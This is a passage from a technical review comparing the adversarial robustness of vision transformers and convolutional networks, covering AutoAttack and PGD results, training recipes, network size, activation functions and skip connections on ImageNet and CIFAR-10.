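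Under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.001, DeiT-S kept 22.1% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 17.8%. Of the images each network initially classified correctly, the attack succeeded on about 71% for DeiT-S and 77% for ResNet-50. At 4/255, both networks had 0% accuracy. The smaller budget is about a quarter of one brightness step, too little to store in an ordinary image file. The small gap between the networks may not come from the architecture, because their training also differed. DeiT-S was trained on heavily distorted and blended images, and ResNet-50 was not.

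The ranking of ordinary networks can also change with the strength of the attack. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) compared ImageNet networks that had learned visual features without labels, using the DINO method. A transformer and a ResNet had clean accuracies within two points of each other. Under one FGSM setting, the transformer kept 51.42% accuracy and the ResNet 24.68%, but under a harsher setting the transformer kept 0.97% and the ResNet 5.66%.

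Bai and colleagues then trained both networks on single-step adversarial examples at 4/255. DeiT-S used GELU, a smooth activation function, while ResNet-50 used ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. They also trained a ResNet-50 with GELU.

| Network | Activation | Clean accuracy | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77% | 32.26% | 26.41% |
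| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38% | 40.27% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50% | 40.32% | 35.50% |

The transformer's nine-point lead under AutoAttack disappeared when the convolutional network used the same activation. The two networks then matched to within 0.01 points, though a match that close is partly luck, because the sampling error on 50,000 images is about 0.2 points.

The two networks' training still differed, because neither worked well with the other's recipe. When Bai and colleagues gave DeiT-S the ResNet's recipe, its accuracy under 100-step PGD fell by 8.4 points to 31.9%, about the same as the ReLU network's. When they gave ResNet-50 the transformer's optimizer, AdamW, training collapsed. Even with its usual recipe, DeiT-S reached only about 4% accuracy under five-step PGD. Introducing the image distortions gradually raised this to about 44%.

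Training accounted for an even larger gap under a different attack, which placed four textured patches over at most a tenth of the picture. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 19.7% accuracy and DeiT-S kept 47.7%, but a ResNet-50 trained with two of the image distortions used to train DeiT-S kept 52.4%. One of these distortions, CutMix, pastes part of one photograph into another, which helps a network learn to ignore pasted patches.

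A later review, *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), also attributes the early claims to unequal comparisons. It adds that strong PGD and C&W attacks reduce transformers' accuracy to near zero, much as they do for convolutional networks.

### Larger networks on ImageNet

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent results for four larger networks, all adversarially trained on three-step PGD examples at 4/255 with 224 × 224 inputs. The accuracies are for the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs, and the attack is AutoAttack at 4/255. The last column is calculated from the accuracies.

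| Network | Type | Parameters | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Success on initially correct images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Convolutional | 44.5 million | 71.0% | 42.2% | 40.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 86.6 million | 74.7% | 49.7% | 33.5% |
| ConvNeXt-L | Convolutional | 197.8 million | 78.8% | 60.1% | 23.7% |
| Swin-L | Transformer | 196.5 million | 79.7% | 62.3% | 21.8% |

The transformer scores higher within each neighbouring pair, but the large convolutional network scores more than ten points higher than the smaller transformer. The fairest comparison is between ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, which are almost the same size and were both trained for 300 epochs with AdamW and strong image distortions. Swin-L leads by 2.2 points, or 22 photographs, and about one point of that would be expected from its higher clean accuracy alone.

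About five of the 20 points of robust accuracy between Swin-L and ResNet-101 also come from Swin-L's better clean accuracy. If AutoAttack had succeeded as often on the images Swin-L classified correctly as it did on ResNet-101's, Swin-L would have 47.4% robust accuracy. The other 15 points could come from Swin-L's architecture, size, or training, since ResNet-101 was trained on a shorter schedule with weaker distortions.

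The training recipe can matter this much even when the architecture stays fixed. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) trained ViT-B for ten epochs and measured 28.81% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. A modified training method raised this to 34.62%. The same method raised Swin-B, another transformer, only from 37.91% to 38.61%, so the gap between the two shrank from 9.1 points to 4.0. Reznik and colleagues list a ViT-B/16 trained for 300 epochs at 49.7%, although that figure comes from a smaller set of photographs.

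### A close match on CIFAR-10

WideResNets, ResNets with many filters per layer, long ranked highest on CIFAR-10. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, AAAI 2025) compared them with transformers under AutoAttack at 8/255. The main change was to train the transformers on tens of millions of images generated by a diffusion model, as earlier researchers had done with WideResNets.

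| Network | Parameters | Generated pictures | Epochs | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 1 million | 400 | 88.57% | 63.74% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 100 million | 2,000 | 88.74% | 66.11% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 50 million | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 50 million | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 50 million | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
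| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 50 million | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.94% |

The models in the third and fourth rows are the most closely matched, because both trained on the same generated images with the same batch size and number of epochs. ViT-B/2 scored 0.62 points higher with about a third of the parameters. That difference is 62 of the 10,000 test images, and each score has a sampling error of about 0.45 points.

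Some settings still differed. Both networks were trained with TRADES, which uses a weight, β, to balance robustness against clean accuracy. Wu and colleagues tested five values of β for the transformer and used 3, while 5 had worked best for WideResNets. With a β of 5 and the label smoothing from their own WideResNet run, the transformer scored 71.07%, which reduces its lead to 0.38 points.

The optimizers also differed. The WideResNet was trained with SGD, but the transformer reached only 75.06% clean accuracy that way, compared with 94.35% with a newer optimizer, Lion. Lion raised a smaller WideResNet's accuracy under AutoAttack only from 67.31% to 67.42%, so the change of optimizer alone probably does not explain the transformer's result.

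Better data made far more difference than either architecture or optimizer. WideResNet-70-16 gained seven points between the first and third rows with the same design. The number of epochs and other settings also differed between those rows, but the gain is more than ten times the transformer's lead.

The ranking could well reverse without generated images. ViT-B/2 kept 56.85% accuracy under 40-step PGD when trained for 1,000 epochs on only the original CIFAR-10 images, compared with 73.77% when nine tenths of its training images were generated. In 2020, RobustBench listed a WideResNet-70-16 trained without extra data at 57.14% accuracy under AutoAttack, which is stronger than PGD. However, Wu and colleagues trained the transformer without early stopping, which may have reduced its robustness in this test.

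### Width and depth

Kurakin and colleagues tested size more directly by changing only the number of filters in Inception v3, from half to twice the usual number. Wider networks are more accurate on clean images, so the researchers divided accuracy under attack by clean accuracy. This ratio is one minus the attack's success rate on images the network originally classified correctly.

Among the networks without adversarial training, those of intermediate width were the most robust. Robustness rose steadily with width in the networks trained on single-step adversarial examples. At twice the usual width, the ratio was close to 1 under single-step attacks, so these attacks almost never succeeded. Wider networks generally did better under iterative attacks too, but none came near a ratio of 1.

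They also added two blocks of layers to Inception v3. The table gives top-1 accuracy under a single-step attack towards the least likely class, with perturbation budgets on the 0–255 pixel scale.

| Network | Training | No attack | ε = 2 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Ordinary | 78.4% | 30.8% | 29.5% |
| Deeper version | Ordinary | 78.7% | 33.5% | 31.6% |
| Inception v3 | Adversarial | 77.6% | 73.5% | 73.9% |
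| Deeper version | Adversarial | 78.1% | 75.4% | 74.4% |

At ε = 2, the extra layers reduced the success rate on initially correct images from about 61% to 57% with ordinary training, and from 5.3% to 3.5% with adversarial training. The drop with adversarial training is smaller in percentage points but proportionally larger.

Larger adversarially trained networks may do better against single-step attacks partly because they are better at masking their gradients. The trend under iterative attacks is therefore better evidence that width helps, but it is weaker than the single-step trend.

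WideResNets trained on multi-step examples show the effect of size without this problem. WideResNet-70-16 is both deeper and wider than WideResNet-28-10 and has about seven times as many parameters. In the results that Wu and colleagues collected for CIFAR-10, the larger network did better under AutoAttack in each of these three training set-ups:

| Generated pictures | Epochs | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 |
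|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 400 | 61.51% | 63.74% |
| 100 million | 2,000 | 63.38% | 66.11% |
| 20 million (smaller network) or 50 million (larger) | 2,400 or 2,000 | 67.31% | 70.69% |

The gains are between two and three and a half points. The smaller network in the last row still beats the larger one in the row above it, so better data and training made up for a sevenfold difference in size. Among the transformers, going from 85 to 302 million parameters at 2,000 epochs added only 0.86 points, and training the larger one for a further 8,000 epochs added 2.77.

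### The highest robust accuracies

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a WideResNet-94-16 trained with 300 million generated images ranked first on RobustBench in April 2026, with 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. Wu and colleagues report higher robust accuracy for the ViT-L/2 trained for 10,000 epochs, with 74.97% in their summary of results and 74.94% in their detailed table.

Madry's network, at 44.04%, was also a WideResNet, so most of the progress since then has come within that family, through larger networks, more data and better training.

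The leaderboard also lists a score of 75.28% for the same WideResNet-94-16 with an added step from *MeanSparse* (2024). Before each activation, this step blocks small variations around a feature's average value. This also flattens the function there, which can leave an attack without a usable gradient. When evaluators used a stronger attack, APGD with BPDA, accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below the figure for the network without the added step.

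In Bunzel's July 2026 survey of RobustBench, the top ImageNet model at 4/255 is a Swin-L with the MeanSparse step, at 62.12% robust and 78.80% clean accuracy. Given the drop on CIFAR-10, a similar attack might lower the robust accuracy, so 62.12% is best treated as an upper bound. Reznik and colleagues list 62.3% for a plain Swin-L, but on a different sample of photographs, so the two figures do not show whether MeanSparse helps. The newest model in Bunzel's survey dates from 2024.

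Bunzel found that 30 adversarially trained ImageNet networks were more robust than ordinary networks with the same architecture, but their clean accuracy was on average 8.52 points lower.

### Input dimension and gradient size

For a small enough change, the lead of the true class's logit over its rival falls by at most ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. The smallest L∞ change that flips the label is therefore approximately

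ε ≈ lead ÷ (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|)

where g is the gradient of the lead with respect to the pixels. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values. If the lead is 6 and the entries average 0.02 in magnitude, the sum is about 3,011 and the label flips at 0.002, or half a brightness step.

The formula shows why networks should be compared at the same input resolution. A 299 × 299 image has 1.78 times as many values as a 224 × 224 one. Suppose the average gradient entry shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved for many untrained networks. The sum then grows by a third, and the required change shrinks by a quarter if the lead stays the same. Trained networks need not follow this rule, since Tanay and Griffin enlarged MNIST digits without making them easier to attack.

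Correcting for resolution afterwards can introduce an error. Su and colleagues divided each L2 change by the number of pixels. If every value moves by the same amount, the L2 length grows only with the square root of that number, so the division makes a network with 299×299 inputs look about 25% easier to attack than one with 224×224 inputs.

Differences between architectures at the same resolution, such as those between the DeiT-S and ResNet-50 results, must come from the lead, the gradient or the curvature of the network, because the input dimension is the same. Training also changes all three.

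### Smooth activation functions

ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 when its input passes zero, while GELU's changes gradually. Bai and colleagues say this jump is the reason ReLU weakens adversarial training. If the gradient changes abruptly, the few steps taken during training find weaker adversarial examples, and the network learns less from them.

Their comparison of ReLU and GELU is the clearest test of an architectural mechanism because only the ResNet-50's activation function changed. Switching from ReLU to GELU raised its accuracy by 9.1 points under AutoAttack and by 0.6 points on clean images. The gain under AutoAttack is unlikely to come from the attack failing to find a gradient, since AutoAttack includes one method that doesn't use gradients.

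A smooth activation has much less effect without adversarial training. Kurakin and colleagues replaced ReLU with ELU, another smooth function, in an ordinary Inception v3. The table gives error rates on 1,000 ImageNet photographs at ε = 16 on the 0–255 scale, with two separately trained ReLU networks for comparison.

| Attack | First ReLU network | Second ReLU network | ELU network |
|---|---|---|---|
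| FGSM | 65% | 66% | 70% |
| Basic iterative | 78% | 79% | 74% |
| Iterative least-likely class | 100% | 99% | 100% |

ELU looks worse under FGSM and better under the basic iterative method, while the strongest attack defeats all three networks.

Smoothness is not always enough with adversarial training either. When Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on single-step adversarial examples, using tanh instead of ReLU reduced clean accuracy by 2% to 3% and accuracy under single-step attacks by 10% to 20%. Tanh is smooth but flattens for large inputs, which can make the network harder to train. However, every alternative to ReLU they tried improved accuracy on some iterative examples.

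### Skip connections, patches and attention

A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the gradient can bypass the layer. In a simplified network with one value per layer, a layer with a slope of 0.1 multiplies the gradient by 0.1 without a skip connection and by 1.1 with one. Ten such layers multiply it by 10⁻¹⁰ without skip connections and by about 2.6 with them. Skip connections could therefore give an attacker a more usable gradient, but they also change the logits, so they don't necessarily make the label easier to flip.

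The comparison by Su and colleagues does not test this idea. AlexNet and the VGG networks, which have no skip connections, needed larger changes than the most accurate ResNet, but they are also older and less accurate, and differ from it in many other ways. A direct test would remove or weaken the skip connections in one design and retrain it with the same procedure to similar clean accuracy.

Patches and attention could matter because they change how a local perturbation spreads. In a convolutional network, it reaches distant parts of the image only after several layers. Self-attention can spread it across the whole image in one layer, but can also limit its effect by giving the disturbed patch little weight. These effects oppose each other, so the design alone is not enough to predict which kind of network should be more robust.

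Wu and colleagues favour attention as an explanation for their CIFAR-10 results. Their heat maps of the image areas that most influenced each network covered the whole object for the transformer but mainly the centre of the picture for the WideResNet. The two networks also differed in optimizer and loss settings, so the maps do not show that attention caused the difference in robust accuracy.

The matched comparison by Bai and colleagues is stronger evidence against a large benefit from patches, because a transformer and a convolutional network of similar size tied once both used GELU. However, the study compared whole designs, so patches might help while some other feature of the transformer hurts. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) notes that earlier comparisons mostly measured performance and did not analyse what attention does during adversarial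 training.
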